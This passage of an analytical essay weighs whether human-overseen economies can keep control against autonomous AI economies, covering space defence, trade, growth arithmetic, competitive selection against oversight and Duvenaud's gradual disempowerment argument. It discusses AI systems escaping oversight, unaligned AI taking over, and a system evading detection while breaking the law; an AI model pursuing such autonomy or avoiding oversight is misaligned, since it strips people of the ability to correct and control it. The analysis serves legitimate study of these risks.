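If a small garrison can hold a galaxy against a much larger fleet, a locust can't take what others have already settled. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence has this advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on his talk put the probability at perhaps 80% and estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. The 80% is an intuition, because no such war has been fought and the weapons don't exist.

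Torres argued in Nautilus that spreading through space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that Torres's picture of a war of all against all is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a good future in space.

Strong defences would let an overseen civilisation take its time deciding how to use its territory, without fear of a faster neighbour. But they would also prevent it from ever taking a galaxy that a rival had reached first. If attack were stronger than defence, it could still capture such a galaxy, though it could also lose everything to a rival that had grown larger.

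A slow but careful side would do best if defences were strong and the parties had agreed on who gets the unclaimed galaxies, since the order of arrival would then not matter. The parties would have to build that agreement into their probes before launch, because they couldn't enforce it afterwards over such distances.

### Whether one weakness is enough

Dai's argument holds only if a weakness in one area outweighs strengths in all the others. This is most plausible in war, where an enemy can choose to attack the weak point. Even there, Carlsmith doubts that competitors fall on a single scale from weak to strong. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so the outcome depends largely on who chooses where they fight.

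In peacetime, trade can partly make up for a weakness. Suppose that in a day an autonomous economy can make 10 computers or 10 rockets, and an overseen one can make 9 computers or 5 rockets. The overseen economy is worse at both, especially rockets. If it makes only computers and buys rockets at 1.4 computers each, it gets 6.4 rockets a day instead of 5. The autonomous economy benefits too, because it gets 1.4 computers for each rocket it sells and could have made only one computer in its place. But trade can't close the whole gap, and the autonomous side may refuse to sell rockets to a country it plans to attack.

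People also start with nearly all the resources. If they control 99% and their resources grow 1% more slowly than those of autonomous rivals, the rivals need more than 660 doublings to catch up. Over the 44 doublings available within the solar system, people's share would fall only from 99% to about 98.6%. If their resources grew 10% more slowly, people would lose their majority after 66 doublings, which is still more than the solar system allows. If their resources grew half as fast, they would lose it after 13. So Christiano's 1% overhead would be safe for a very long time if it slowed growth by no more than 1%, but a human approval requirement that halved growth would not be.

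Christiano noted that a majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying its strategy, for instance by shutting down an unaligned AI. This works only if the majority notices in time and can act together. One critic of his post argued that, with current technology, a hidden group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory if it struck first. The growth arithmetic doesn't account for such an attack, because it assumes that both sides survive and keep growing.

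### Selection against oversight

People might also give up oversight without losing a war or a majority. Some AI researchers expect something like natural selection to remove it, which could produce an unsupervised economy even if no company wants one. Companies use many different AI systems and copy the ones that do best. A supervisor who hasn't corrected a system for a year looks like a waste of money. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must obey it.

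Companies could abandon oversight much faster by copying competitors than through differences in growth alone. If a tenth of the companies that still have oversight drop it each year, 35% of those that started with it will still have it after ten years and 12% after twenty.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), expects governments to face similar pressure. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he predicted that politicians would promise to keep humans in the loop but would fail to do so because it would be so much less effective than the alternative. He argued that states have treated their citizens well for the last few centuries partly because they needed them as workers and soldiers. Once AI can do both jobs, he thinks, a government that protects its citizens' freedoms may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

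Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and become richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud answered that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that he had no conclusive story about how people would lose even a small income from their property. He thought it plausible that they would keep it, but that they would be very vulnerable as owners of an economy they neither ran nor understood. A small share of an enormous economy could still make everyone rich, at least until land or energy became scarce, but it would not give them much say in what happened to the rest.

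Selection can also favour oversight. Suppose companies without oversight gain 1% a year on the others, but accidents ruin one in a hundred of them each year. Their combined share then hardly changes. Customers and insurers may also prefer supervised systems because of this risk. This advantage disappears once autonomous systems are reliable, and it doesn't arise from accidents that ruin the careful companies as well.

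Selection is also weaker when competitors agree on limits. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that how our descendants treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, but he finds the necessary power frightening. The constraints might include limits on reproduction, technology and expansion, and they could produce a stagnant or oppressive world. A law requiring every company to keep human review would be much milder, but it would still have to bind foreign competitors, and governments would have to enforce it under the pressures Duvenaud describes.
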